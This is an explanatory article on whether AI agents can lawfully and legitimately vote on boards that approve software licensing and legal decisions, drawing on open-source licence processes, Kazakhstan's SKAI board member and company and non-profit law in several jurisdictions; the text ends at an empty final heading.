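# Can AI agents legitimately sit and vote on a body that approves legal and licensing decisions?

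## What the body decides and what a member does

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and can act, for example by reading a set of papers and then casting a vote. Some organisations have begun to give AI systems places on their governance bodies, meaning the boards, committees and councils whose votes bind the organisation. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, for example, says that its AI director, SKAI, votes. Whether an AI agent can legitimately vote is a harder question on a body that rules on legal matters, such as who may use a piece of software and on what terms, because its votes can decide the rights of people who are not members.

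The body may be a company board, which directs the company and approves its larger contracts and lawsuits, or a foundation board, which does the same for a non-profit. Some software foundations look after code that volunteers and competing companies write together. Either board may set up a licence committee, often with lawyers on it, to study licensing questions and report back. The body may also be a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that votes and moves funds through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A DAO's members may leave routine work to a small council or committee and vote on the rest themselves.

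### Copyright, licences and patents

Whoever writes a program, or their employer, normally owns the copyright and so decides who may copy, change or distribute the code. A licence is the owner's permission to do those things, usually with conditions, and an open-source licence gives that permission to everybody. Permissive licences require little beyond keeping the author's notices. Copyleft licences, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, require anyone who distributes a program that includes the code to offer the whole program on the same terms. A project under "GPL-2.0-only" offers its code under version 2 of the GPL and no later version.

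A patent protects an invention, however anyone writes it down. Its owner can stop other people from making or selling the invention even if they wrote all their own code, so a user with a valid copyright licence may still infringe a patent. Sinclair's *Licence Profile* describes the Apache License 2.0 (Apache-2.0), a permissive licence, as having a developed copyright grant alongside a patent grant. A contributor who agrees to it therefore also gives permission to use any of their patents that their own contribution would otherwise infringe.

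The patent terms also limit which code can be combined with Apache-2.0 code. According to the Apache Software Foundation, which publishes the licence, the Free Software Foundation (the publisher of the GPL) has never considered Apache-2.0 compatible with GPL version 2. Its reason is that Apache-2.0 contains patent termination and indemnity terms that GPL version 2 lacks, and GPL version 2 forbids adding restrictions. On that view, nobody can distribute a program that combines code under the two licences and comply with both. The GNU Project's *License Compatibility and Relicensing* explains that GPL version 3 removed the conflict over patents, but it remains for projects licensed under version 2 only.

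### The decisions

These decisions differ most in whose rights they affect. Approving a licence affects the rights of very few people. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that publishes the Open Source Definition, reviews licence texts submitted to it. Under the OSI's *The License Review process* (2006), anyone may comment on a public mailing list, normally for 60 days. A License Committee then looks for consensus and sends the board a recommendation to vote on. Some of the criteria are close to mechanical, such as the requirement that any licensor can reuse the text. Others require judgement, and reviewers may reject a licence they agree fails to protect software freedom even if they cannot name the criterion it breaks. At a meeting recorded in the OSI's *2026-05-22 Board Meeting* (2026), the six directors present followed the committee's advice and rejected four licences.

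A licence exception is a body's permission to depart from its standard licence in one case. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts software for running large computer systems, uses Apache-2.0 for code by default, but its projects often need third-party components published under other licences. Under CNCF's *License Exceptions*, staff sort the requests, a Legal Committee of attorneys from member companies advises, and the Governing Board decides. The board can also add conditions. In resolutions of 12 January 2026, it approved the use of a security component called libpathrs, as the committee had recommended, and added a requirement that projects building the component into their own program choose the Mozilla licence from the two on offer and declare the choice in their documentation (CNCF, 2026).

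DAOs make such decisions too. Uniswap, a system for trading crypto-assets, published its fourth version under a licence that bars commercial use without special permission until 2027 at the latest. In May 2025 its DAO voted 43,571,685 to 5 to pass *Establish Uniswap v4 Licensing Process*, in which abdullahumar, juanbug and alicecorsini proposed a blanket permission for the Uniswap Foundation. The proposal let a committee maintain the list of official deployments but left the register of licence permissions to the full vote, because of the register's "delicate legal underpinnings". For the previous version, the Uniswap Foundation explained that it was unclear whether the DAO could legally hold intellectual property, so a company, Uniswap Labs, kept the copyright. The DAO could grant exceptions only because Uniswap Labs had written that power into the licence.

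Relicensing, which means changing the licence terms of an existing work, raises this problem of ownership. A project with hundreds of contributors can have hundreds of copyright owners. In *PHP License Metamorphoses to BSD*, Meeker (2025), a lawyer who specialises in open source, explains that unless contributors have signed a contributor agreement, the project must get permission from all of them to change the licence on their contributions. The programming language PHP didn't need every contributor's permission because its old licence allowed a named group to issue new versions. Ramsey (2026), who led the change, still had to find each original member of that group and get their written consent.

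OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had to ask its contributors to agree to a license change. By the time of *Seeking Last Group of Contributors* (2018), more than 600 people had replied and over 98% of them had agreed. The project removed the code of those who refused and kept searching for about two dozen people it had not found, even though they had made only 59 of more than 32,300 changes. In *License change agreement*, a subscriber to the project's developer mailing list had objected that neither a majority vote nor silence can replace each author's explicit consent. The subscriber, who claimed to have contributed at most a small patch, called the planned procedure illegal. The objection to majority votes is consistent with Meeker's rule.

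Projects have some discretion in marginal cases. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, had about 32 million lines of code to relicense. According to the LLVM Project's *August 2022 LLVM relicensing update & further suggestions for help* (2022), 2% of the lines were still not relicensed, and the project was trying to find ways to contact 421 individuals. In May 2022 its foundation's board decided to assume that contributions of ten lines or fewer are not original enough to attract copyright, so the contributors need not sign. The project concedes that people could interpret the originality test in many ways. A board that adopts such an assumption is deciding how much legal risk to accept, and its vote does not change who owns the code.

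An organisation that licenses a patent or settles a claim usually gives up something of its own. A board that licenses a patent gives up the power to stop the other party from using the invention, perhaps for a fee. A settlement ends a legal claim on agreed terms. Blockworks' *ENS DAO approves $300k settlement to end eth.link domain lawsuit* reported that members of the DAO of ENS, a naming system for blockchain addresses, accepted a settlement offer over the web domain eth.link. Under the offer, the other side would receive $300,000, ENS would keep the domain, and the agreement would include confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses.

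### The parts of a seat

A board seat has several parts, and an organisation could give an AI system some of them and not others. The Open Source Initiative's *Bylaws* (2006) show most of these parts.

A member must first be eligible. An organisation may restrict eligibility by type of person. The OpenInfra Foundation, for example, requires its individual members to be natural persons, meaning human beings rather than legal persons such as companies. Some countries' laws impose the same limit on company directors. Eligibility may also depend on a formality. Brockmeier (2025) reported that three candidates dropped out of the count in OSI's March 2025 election because they had not signed the board agreement.

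An OSI director has an absolute right to inspect and copy all the corporation's records at any reasonable time. An AI member with this right could see confidential advice from the organisation's lawyers, and the company that runs the underlying model might then hold a copy.

A director's access comes with a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and in the interest of the people the director decides for.

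A member also votes and, separately, counts toward the quorum, the number of eligible members who must take part for a vote to be valid. At OSI, four directors are normally a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. One role can matter much more than the other. In the Uniswap vote, the five votes against made no difference, but the quorum was 40 million votes, so the proposal would have failed if supporters with about 3.6 million votes had stayed away. Each OSI director has even more weight when the board decides without a meeting, because every director must then consent in writing.

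Liability means that a member can face claims over what the body did. OSI promises to cover its directors' legal expenses, judgments and fines as far as the law permits, and may buy insurance for them. Both protections make sense only if a director can be sued.

Two thirds of OSI's authorised directors can vote to remove a director, and a seat can also become vacant through death, resignation, a felony conviction or a court's finding of unsound mind. A supplier can withdraw the model behind an AI member, or update it in a way that changes how the member votes, and the bylaws have no clause for either event.

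The same bylaws already provide a way to separate these functions. People who are not directors may sit on a board committee without a vote. They may also vote there, but the committee's acts are then advisory until the board approves them. If an AI system voted on such a committee, its vote would count towards a recommendation but would not be binding.

### Roles an AI system can hold

In its most limited role, an AI system is a tool. A member asks it to scan code for licence notices or summarise a contract, and then decides. An AI observer receives the papers and follows the meetings. An AI adviser also gives opinions, much as CNCF's Legal Committee does, and the members may follow or ignore them. Neither the observer nor the adviser has a counted vote, but an AI member holds a seat and its vote is counted with everyone else's.

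The holder of a veto cannot carry a motion alone but can stop one. Kole, in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, gives the example of Vital, a system that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced as a board member in 2014. Vital had no vote, and Kole groups it with Aiden Insight, the non-voting AI system that an Abu Dhabi holding company added to its board in 2024. But the human directors of Deep Knowledge Ventures had agreed to invest only if Vital corroborated the decision. While they kept to that agreement, they could not outvote Vital as they could a member with one vote in seven, so a "non-voting" label is a poor guide to a system's power.

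The most powerful role an AI agent could have is sole decider, with no human vote on the individual case. CNCF policy already does something similar without AI by automatically approving third-party components that meet fixed criteria. But the human board chose those criteria in advance, and anyone can check a component against them. An AI agent that decided open-ended requests alone would be exercising judgement, which is more to delegate than applying fixed criteria.

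### Three senses of legitimacy

People who call a decision legitimate may mean that it is legally valid. If only three directors had attended OSI's meeting in May 2026, one short of the normal quorum, their rejection of the four licences would not have been an act of the board, even if their reasons were sound.

They may instead mean that the decision is morally justified because the body had good reason to decide for the people it binds and treated them fairly. When PHP changed its licence, the written consents supplied the legal authority, and Ramsey also allowed six months of public discussion before the vote, as LWN's *The retirement of the PHP license* (2026) records. That gave users and contributors time to object, which counts in favour of the decision whether or not any rule required the discussion.

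Or they may mean that the people affected in fact accept the result. OSI announced the winners of its 2025 election, but Brockmeier found that some participants and observers thought the outcome was tainted. People can reject a valid result, and a community can also go along with a decision that its board had no power to make.

### A licence change that passes by one vote

In a hypothetical case, a software foundation has a licence board of five human and two AI members, each with a full vote. Five members make a quorum. The foundation looks after a project under GPL-2.0-only with 400 contributors and no agreement assigning their rights to the foundation. It cannot reach 38 of the contributors.

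The board votes on a motion to relicense the project under Apache-2.0. Three of the five human members vote against it, but both AI members vote in favour, and the motion passes by 4 votes to 3.

The foundation can't change the licence by issuing a later version of it, as PHP could. The word "only" rules out later versions of the GPL, and the Free Software Foundation writes those anyway. If the Free Software Foundation is right that the old licence and Apache-2.0 are incompatible, the foundation also can't leave the missing contributors' code under the old licence and publish the rest under Apache-2.0 alone. The 38 missing contributors are 9.5% of the total, but their share of the code could be very different, as LLVM's 421 individuals, who accounted for 2% of lines, suggest.

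The margin is also unusual. In *Proposed license decision process*, a former OSI director recalled that every licence vote they took part in during six years on that board was unanimous. PHP's vote was unanimous too.

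## AI systems that have been given seats

SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) is the closest real counterpart to the AI members in the foundation's case. It holds a seat on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, a joint-stock company that owns some of the country's largest businesses in oil and gas, mining, transport and telecoms. The president put the fund's assets at $96 billion (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). The Kazakh government is the only shareholder and elects the directors, and the prime minister chairs the board.

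### What SKAI does on the board

The government elected SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025, the day after a presidential aide's time on it ended. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The system is based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents from the fund's archive.

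SKAI first took part in a meeting in October 2025. The official account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), credits the system with forecasting risks and producing "substantiated recommendations and decisions on each agenda item". But the only contribution it describes from that meeting is SKAI's report on procurement, which said that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, 75% more than a year earlier. One of the accompanying figures looks wrong. The number of contracts reportedly rose from 414 to 7,227 while the number of producers fell from 516 to 497, but 414 contracts are too few for 516 producers unless some contracts covered several of them. Any mistake could be SKAI's or the press office's.

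The fund's managing director for digitalisation gave better evidence about the voting at a government briefing in January 2026. According to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), he said that each board meeting has three to seven items, and that SKAI gives an opinion on every item and votes accordingly. He said it had voted in favour on practically all of them, as had the other members. He counted six meetings, which would make between 18 and 42 votes.

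This is the fund's description of its own system. The voting pattern is weak evidence of the quality of SKAI's judgement, because a program that approved every motion without reading the papers would have almost the same record. The few items on which SKAI did not vote in favour would be more informative, but the official did not identify them in the quoted remarks.

The attendance figures in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of its annual report for 2025, suggest that SKAI's vote made little difference to the results. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. The board decides by simple majority, and five human directors took part in every meeting of the year. The board had seven members for most of SKAI's first three months and eight from 20 December, so those five could pass any motion they agreed on, however SKAI voted.

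The board's main business in 2025 included bond issues, the purchase and sale of stakes in other companies, changes to the fund's internal rules, and related-party transactions (deals between the fund and people or companies connected with it). Many of these decisions have legal consequences, but the fund's list contains no copyright, patent or licensing question. The list covers the whole year and does not show which items SKAI voted on.

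Samruk-Kazyna's *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, the Russian edition of its annual report, uses the name SKAI for both the board member and a company-wide set of AI assistants for staff. Claims about SKAI's legal work therefore need some care, because the assistants cover seven areas, one of which is risk management and legal matters. An assistant's output reaches the board only if somebody puts it in the board papers. In January 2026, the fund's chief executive said he expected 70% of management decisions to involve AI within two years, according to Profit.kz's *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде*. The fund could reach that target with staff assistants alone, without giving an AI system another vote.

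### From independent director to pilot

The fund has described SKAI's seat in different ways. It announced SKAI as independent, and its formal notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange also called SKAI an independent director, according to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* by Ospanov (2025), a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase. But the *Board of Directors* section of Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report reports eight directors, four of them independent. All four independent directors are human, and SKAI is listed simply as a member.

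The national railway company, which the fund owns, gives a third description in a document it drafted in 2026 for a planned share listing in Hong Kong. The chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis" and lists it separately from the four independent directors.

The difference matters because independent directors are supposed to be free of ties to the owner and the managers, so that they can check both. SKAI would have trouble meeting that standard. According to BAQ.KZ, Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the underlying model, and the government is the fund's only shareholder. SKAI also runs on a supercomputer operated by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies, so it would depend on that company's hardware even if the board were voting on the company's business.

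Only independent directors may join the Audit Committee, which reviews the fund's accounts, internal controls and auditors. SKAI voted on the board's decisions, but at the end of 2025 it was not on this committee or the one for nominations and pay, which both examine matters in detail before the board decides.

### The dispute over Article 54(1)

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies appears to rule out the appointment. Ospanov quotes Article 54(1): "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person." An AI system is not a natural person under Kazakh law.

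The Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders (QAMS) asked the fund to explain. The fund's reply relied on a separate statute, the Law on the National Welfare Fund, which specifically governs Samruk-Kazyna. Under Article 8(1) of that law, the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder, the government. A specific statute can override a general one, so if Article 8(1) let the government elect anyone or anything, the natural-person rule would not apply to this board.

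Ospanov finds two difficulties with the fund's reading. First, the special statute applies the joint-stock company law to the fund unless the statute provides otherwise, and Article 8(1) covers only who elects the directors, with no rule about who can be elected. Second, the reading would seem to let the government elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's domestic company law does not allow.

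Samruk-Kazyna's position is harder to defend because the fund states in its sustainability report that its criteria for selecting and electing directors follow the joint-stock company law. If they do, the criteria include Article 54(1).

QAMS also wrote to the state regulator, the Agency for Regulation and Development of the Financial Market, and published its answer. The answer, as quoted in TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* on 15 January 2026, seriously weakens the fund's argument. The regulator said the natural-person rule is mandatory and applies equally to all joint-stock companies, whoever owns them and whether or not the state has a stake. It added that the fund's corporate governance code does not cover AI, and that an independent director must be a natural person with professional judgement and personal and fiduciary responsibility.

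That last objection would be weaker if SKAI is no longer an independent director, as the later documents suggest. The first objection would remain, because Article 54(1) covers every member of the board. Calling the seat a pilot does not help the fund, since the article as Ospanov quotes it has no exception for trials. On the published arguments the fund has the weaker case, though a court could still accept its reading, because a regulator's letter is not a court judgment.

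### Ballots, quorum and possible challenges

Even if the government could lawfully elect SKAI, the board would have to count its vote correctly. This is hardest in absentee voting, where directors send in ballots instead of meeting. Under Article 58(4) of the joint-stock company law, a decision made this way is valid only if the ballots that arrive in time make up a quorum. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot and whether the board should leave SKAI out when calculating the quorum.

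A person could sign for SKAI, but Article 54(1) also forbids directors to delegate their functions to anyone else. Ospanov points out that people must upload SKAI's papers, configure its participation and perhaps sign its ballots, and that a court could regard this as delegation. The operator would then be using a vote that the shareholder gave to SKAI.

The fund must already have settled how SKAI's ballot reaches the board in an absentee vote. It held 16 of its 21 board meetings in 2025 by absentee vote and five in person, so at least two of the seven meetings after SKAI's election were absentee meetings. SKAI missed only one meeting in all, so it took part in at least one of these.

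The number of human directors taking part gives the fund some protection. If its quorum is a simple majority of members, the five who attended everything would have met it without SKAI. A court might then strike out SKAI's vote but leave the decisions standing, unless it held that an unlawful member's participation invalidates the whole procedure.

The documented complaints concern SKAI's appointment, not any decision of the board. QAMS wrote to the fund and the regulator, and also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment of the appointment. In December 2025, Ospanov discussed a challenge to a board decision as a future risk.

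Few people could bring such a challenge. Under one of the two Article 58 routes Ospanov describes, a shareholder can challenge a decision that breaks the law or the charter and harms the interests of the company or the shareholder. But the fund's only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI. QAMS's members cannot use this route against the fund's board, because the fund has no minority shareholders.

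The other route is open to a director who voted against a decision, or did not take part in the meeting, if the board broke the required procedure. SKAI's near-unanimous record suggests that few directors dissented, but at least one director missed meetings. Yerbolat Dossayev, a presidential official who joined the board on 20 December 2025, missed all three meetings held between then and the end of the year, and SKAI took part in at least two of them.

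Outside investors also carry some of the risk, because the board can set the terms of large bond issues and approve the purchase or sale of major stakes. An investor could complete a deal and later find its approval in dispute. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the group to consider asking for a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part in it. An organisation that gives an AI agent a legally doubtful seat may therefore have to accept less favourable contract terms, even if nobody ever sues.

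Samruk-Kazyna's online list, *Board of Directors*, still included SKAI in late August 2026. In November the security service detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who was also a director, on suspicion of corruption, according to Interfax's *В Астане задержаны главы госфонда "Самрук-Казына" и КТЖ* (2026). The report does not connect the case with SKAI. Kemelova reported that the government appointed a successor on 1 December and that the president, who criticised ineffective boards of directors at the fund, wanted a package of reforms within a month. The reforms could change the board's composition, including SKAI's seat.

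### Observers, advisers and a veto

Most boards that use AI have not gone as far as Samruk-Kazyna. Ospanov, citing the *Harvard Business Review*, writes that AI tools mainly assist individual directors or advise the board as a whole.

Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company created the post of "AI Observer" for Aiden Insight, a system developed by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. Aiden Insight follows discussions as they happen, identifies the main themes and offers analysis and recommendations. Because it is an observer without a vote, nobody has to decide whether it counts toward a quorum or who signs its ballot. It could still influence a result, since directors hear its analysis as they deliberate, but each of them can reject that analysis.

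The United Arab Emirates announced a much larger advisory scheme in June 2025. Its prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. An advisory member, unlike SKAI, has no counted vote. Board minutes would be needed to show how often ministers or directors followed the advice, since the announcement shows only what the government intended.

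Vital had no vote either, but its position was stronger than Aiden Insight's because the directors of Deep Knowledge Ventures had agreed to invest only when it recommended the investment. The agreement covered life-science investments, so it gives no evidence about how an AI system would handle a legal question. It does offer a way around a rule that only natural persons may hold seats, because the directors kept all the formal votes. Whether directors may bind themselves in this way depends on the rules on delegation, not on the rule about who may hold a seat.

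### Seats outside company law

Governments and informal groups can give AI systems positions that company law would not allow. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, as a minister responsible for public procurement. He said that it would take over decisions on tenders step by step. These are legal decisions, since they determine who may contract with the state and losing bidders can contest them. But Diella's title does not establish that it has awarded any contract. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister.

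A founder of the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR), a small advocacy group, told the *Guardian* in 2025 that three humans and seven AIs led it. This does not mean that the AIs hold seats in law, and it is unclear from the description whether their votes are counted or whether the humans can overrule them. The Open Constitution bylaws explicitly admit "electronic persons", a category that could include AI agents. An organisation may choose whom it treats as a member for its own purposes, but its bylaws cannot make software a legal person or override a statute that reserves a board seat for human beings.

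An AI agent may be able to vote in a DAO without being appointed. Many DAOs let token holders pass their voting power to a delegate, who is identified only by a blockchain address. The program that counts the votes checks that the address has authorised the vote, but not whether a person or an AI agent controls the address. In 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, described plans for AI delegates that would learn a member's preferences and vote accordingly. Unlike SKAI, which has one vote of its own, a delegate votes with power that particular token holders have lent it and can take back.

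This openness also makes AI votes in DAOs hard to count. An agent could have voted on a licensing matter like Uniswap's without other members noticing, because its address need not reveal what controls it. No openly operating AI system is known to have decided a copyright, patent or licensing matter. SKAI comes closest to deciding legal questions, because it has a counted vote on a board that approves transactions and internal rules.

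The foundation could not rely on SKAI as a precedent for its licence change. SKAI is one member among seven or eight and has almost always voted with the humans, so few people have had a reason to contest a result. In the foundation's vote, the AI members reversed the human majority. Under rules like Kazakhstan's, each of the three human members who voted against the motion could ask a court to examine how the board counted the AI votes.

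## Check whether the law lets an AI hold the seat

Whether the three dissenters in the foundation's case could win outside Kazakhstan depends first on the foundation's legal form, because that determines which statute governs it. A company, a non-profit corporation, a limited liability company and an unincorporated project may come under different rules even in the same state. The outcome then depends on what the statute says, and after that on the foundation's bylaws. Bylaws can't admit a member that the statute excludes, but they can be stricter than the statute, as the OpenInfra Foundation's rule on individual members may be. Finally, the outcome depends on whether the licence board decides or only recommends, since most eligibility rules cover only those who hold the power to decide.

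### Company directors

The company statutes of Delaware, Germany, Australia and India rule out an AI director. Delaware matters most in the United States because 68% of Fortune 500 companies had their legal home there in 2022, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law says each director "shall be a natural person". Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires each member of the management board to be "a natural person with full legal capacity" (in translation), and applies the same rule to the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. In Australia, section 201B of the Corporations Act 2001 allows only "an individual who is at least 18" to become a director. India's Companies Act 2013 requires a board "consisting of individuals as directors". None of these provisions mentions AI, but they exclude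 it because software is neither a natural person nor an individual.

Other rules in the same statutes often assume a human director too. Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* points out that India requires at least one director to have been resident in the country for 182 days. Every director also needs an identification number that depends on a check against the national identity system. An AI director therefore still could not register if India's parliament deleted only the word "individuals".

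*AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026), a survey by the law firm Freshfields, concludes that AI systems cannot formally be board members in most European jurisdictions and that this is unlikely to change soon. A company may still have an AI system as a non-voting observer.

Some countries let one company serve as a director of another. France allows it for its public limited companies, but the company must name a permanent representative, who has the same duties and liability as a director sitting in their own name. The United Kingdom also currently allows companies to be directors. These rules would not let an AI agent hold a seat itself, because it is not a company. At most, it could run a company that holds the seat.

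### The British rule on human directors

Commentators disagree about whether the United Kingdom already requires every director to be human. Parliament passed the requirement in 2015 as a new section 156A of the *Companies Act 2006*. Under that section, nobody could become a director "unless the person is a natural person", any appointment in breach would be void, and the company would commit an offence by making it. Bar and Bench's article treats this as British law since 2015. But years can pass before a minister brings a British statute into force, and the law firm RWK Goodman (2026) reported in March 2026 that the restriction still had no fixed start date. An undated briefing by another firm, Gateley, also describes the section as not yet in force.

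A later regulation may have added to the confusion. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* brought the provision that contains the new rule into force, but only for section 156B. That section lets the government make exceptions to the rule, but the rule itself does not yet apply.

The older section 155, which is the rule in force now, requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person. A British company with one human director could therefore appoint another company as its second director today. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the plan is to keep allowing this only if all the appointed company's directors are human. Under section 156C, *Existing director who is not a natural person* (2024), non-human directors already in post when section 156A starts would lose office after 12 months unless an exception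 covered them.

None of this lets an AI system hold a seat of its own. Section 155 allows non-human directors, but they must still be legal persons, and British law does not recognise software as one.

### Non-profits, committees and unincorporated projects

Non-profit corporations often have a separate statute. California's governs the Open Source Initiative (OSI) and defines directors as "natural persons", so OSI could not create an AI directorship just by amending its bylaws.

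Delaware law gives non-profits more flexibility than businesses. Both come under the General Corporation Law, but section 141(j) lets a corporation without shareholders provide in its certificate of incorporation for management "in a manner different from that provided in this section". The natural-person rule is in the same section, so a foundation could argue that its certificate may drop the rule. A court might answer that the words concern how a board works, not who may sit on it. The foundation's argument appears untested for AI members, but a software foundation probably has no better one in American corporate law.

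Moving the decision to a committee does not avoid the problem if the committee can bind the organisation. In Delaware, a committee that exercises the board's powers must consist of directors. California also bars non-directors from such committees, which is probably why OSI's bylaws treat the acts of a committee with outside voters as advisory. If the foundation's licence board is a committee of this kind, its AI members must be eligible to be directors. If the licence board only makes recommendations, and an all-human board then votes on them, director-eligibility rules do not bar AI members. But if staff publish a new licence as soon as the "recommendation" passes, the licence board has made the decision.

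Many open-source projects have no legal body. Their maintainers vote under a written charter or by custom, and generally no statute restricts who may take part, so they could give an AI agent a vote now. The agent could not be a party to the maintainers' agreement, and its vote would count only because the maintainers had agreed to follow the result.

### Limited liability companies and DAOs

A limited liability company (LLC) protects its owners, called members, from its debts and lets them write most of the rules for running it. It does not need a board. Delaware's LLC statute allows any "person" to be a manager, and it defines "person" to include companies and other entities as well as human beings. The natural-person rule therefore does not apply to an LLC's manager, but the manager must still be a person under the law.

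Some advocates think American law is looser than this. In an op-ed, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) repeat an argument from 2023 that several states' laws do not clearly rule out a company run by an AI agent alone. Nay founded Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They were promoting a new statute when they wrote the op-ed. Their claim also doesn't establish that an AI agent can hold a seat, because an agent can operate a company day to day without holding any office in it.

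The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill, suggests that existing law is not enough to let an AI agent manage a company. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which has a single member and an AI agent as its manager. The draft gives "person" its ordinary statutory meaning but adds an AI agent only where the word refers to the manager. This addition would probably be unnecessary if software already counted as a person, although lawyers sometimes add words just to be safe.

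According to Fasken, the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. It would begin with a 30-month sandbox, a supervised trial in which a committee decides who may take part. An AIC would need no directors or human managers and could sign contracts in its own name. But the bill would not make the foundation's AI members eligible, because it amends Title 6 of the Delaware Code and the natural-person rule for corporate directors is in Title 8. A state senator had told Delaware News (2025) that the framework would test AI agents "in corporate governance", but the draft would test them in a separate type of company and leave existing boards as they are.

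A 2021 Wyoming law lets an LLC register as a DAO and leave part of its management to smart contracts, the programs that carry out a DAO's rules on a blockchain. A smart contract that releases funds after a vote applies conditions that people set in advance, so permission to use one is a weak legal basis for an AI member that exercises judgement. A 2024 Wyoming law gave DAOs another legal form, the decentralised unincorporated non-profit association.

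*BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a plan that Brooklyn Law School students worked on to make an AI system the managing member of a Wyoming DAO LLC, where it would vote on proposals and sign licensing contracts. The plan depends on what the school calls a "legal fiction of AI personhood", because the system would need legal personality to make valid contracts and owe duties to the other members, and nobody had yet granted that status to an AI system.

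The legal question is simpler when a token holder lets an AI agent cast votes. The law already recognises the holder as a person, and the agent is the holder's tool, so the vote is the holder's own and the DAO statute does not have to recognise the agent.

### State bills on personhood and office

Delaware is considering AI-run companies, but other American states are moving to rule out the personhood that the Brooklyn plan needs. Idaho was the first to bar AI personhood. Utah followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids any government entity from granting or recognising the personhood of artificial intelligence, plants, weather or bodies of water.

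Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, the new law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) listed the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives among the reasons for the bill. FastDemocracy's summary does not mention directors, but the law affects them through other statutes, because software no longer qualifies wherever Tennessee lets a "person" hold an office.

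The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment. The phrase "similar role" could include a voting seat on a licence board, even in an organisation that the natural-person rule does not cover. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' page on *House Bill 469*. Missouri legislators proposed the same kind of ban in the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* of 2026, after a similar bill in 2025.

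Oklahoma's attempt to ban AI personhood seems to have failed. LexBlog reported that the state's House passed the ban by 94 votes to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. In June the sponsor was talking about reintroducing new versions of some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

### Ways round the rule

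In *Codifying Command*, Kelley (2026) argues that companies can bring AI into their boards before legislatures act, and examines three ways to do it: a power of attorney, a company that serves as a wrapper for the AI, and a bylaw that delegates the decision. Each could give an AI agent influence, but none reliably gives it a valid vote of its own.

Under American corporate law, a human director generally can't use a power of attorney, a document authorising someone else to act for them, to let an AI agent vote in their place. Directors generally may not vote by proxy, even through another human, because the people who elected them are entitled to their personal judgement. In addition, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and on that view a program can't be anyone's agent in the legal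 sense. Shareholders and the members of many non-profits may vote by proxy. They could let software choose how to fill in the form, but the vote would still be theirs.

A wrapper is a company that holds the seat while an AI agent runs the company. A wrapper cannot hold a seat in Delaware, Germany, Australia or India, where directors cannot be companies. In the United Kingdom, a wrapper could take a seat today alongside a human director. The vote would belong to the wrapper, and whoever legally controls the wrapper could overrule or replace the AI agent. A British wrapper would also need its own human director.

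The wrapper works better with an LLC, because an LLC's manager can be a company. Someone must still have legal authority to act for the wrapper, and for now that requires a human somewhere in the chain. If Delaware passes its bill, an AIC with an AI agent as its only manager might be able to fill the role.

A bylaw that gives the decision to an AI agent is the simplest option to write but probably the weakest, because a bylaw cannot override a statute. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law lets a corporation transfer board powers to other "person or persons", but only through its certificate of incorporation, and software is not a person. A bylaw can validly create an advisory seat or require the board to hear the AI agent's opinion before voting. If it requires the directors to follow that opinion, it is subject to the separate limits on what eligible directors may delegate.

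Kelley accepts that statutes currently limit AI to non-voting roles. An organisation that adopts one of these models should therefore describe the AI agent as an adviser and count only the votes of the people who hold office.

### The case for changing the rule

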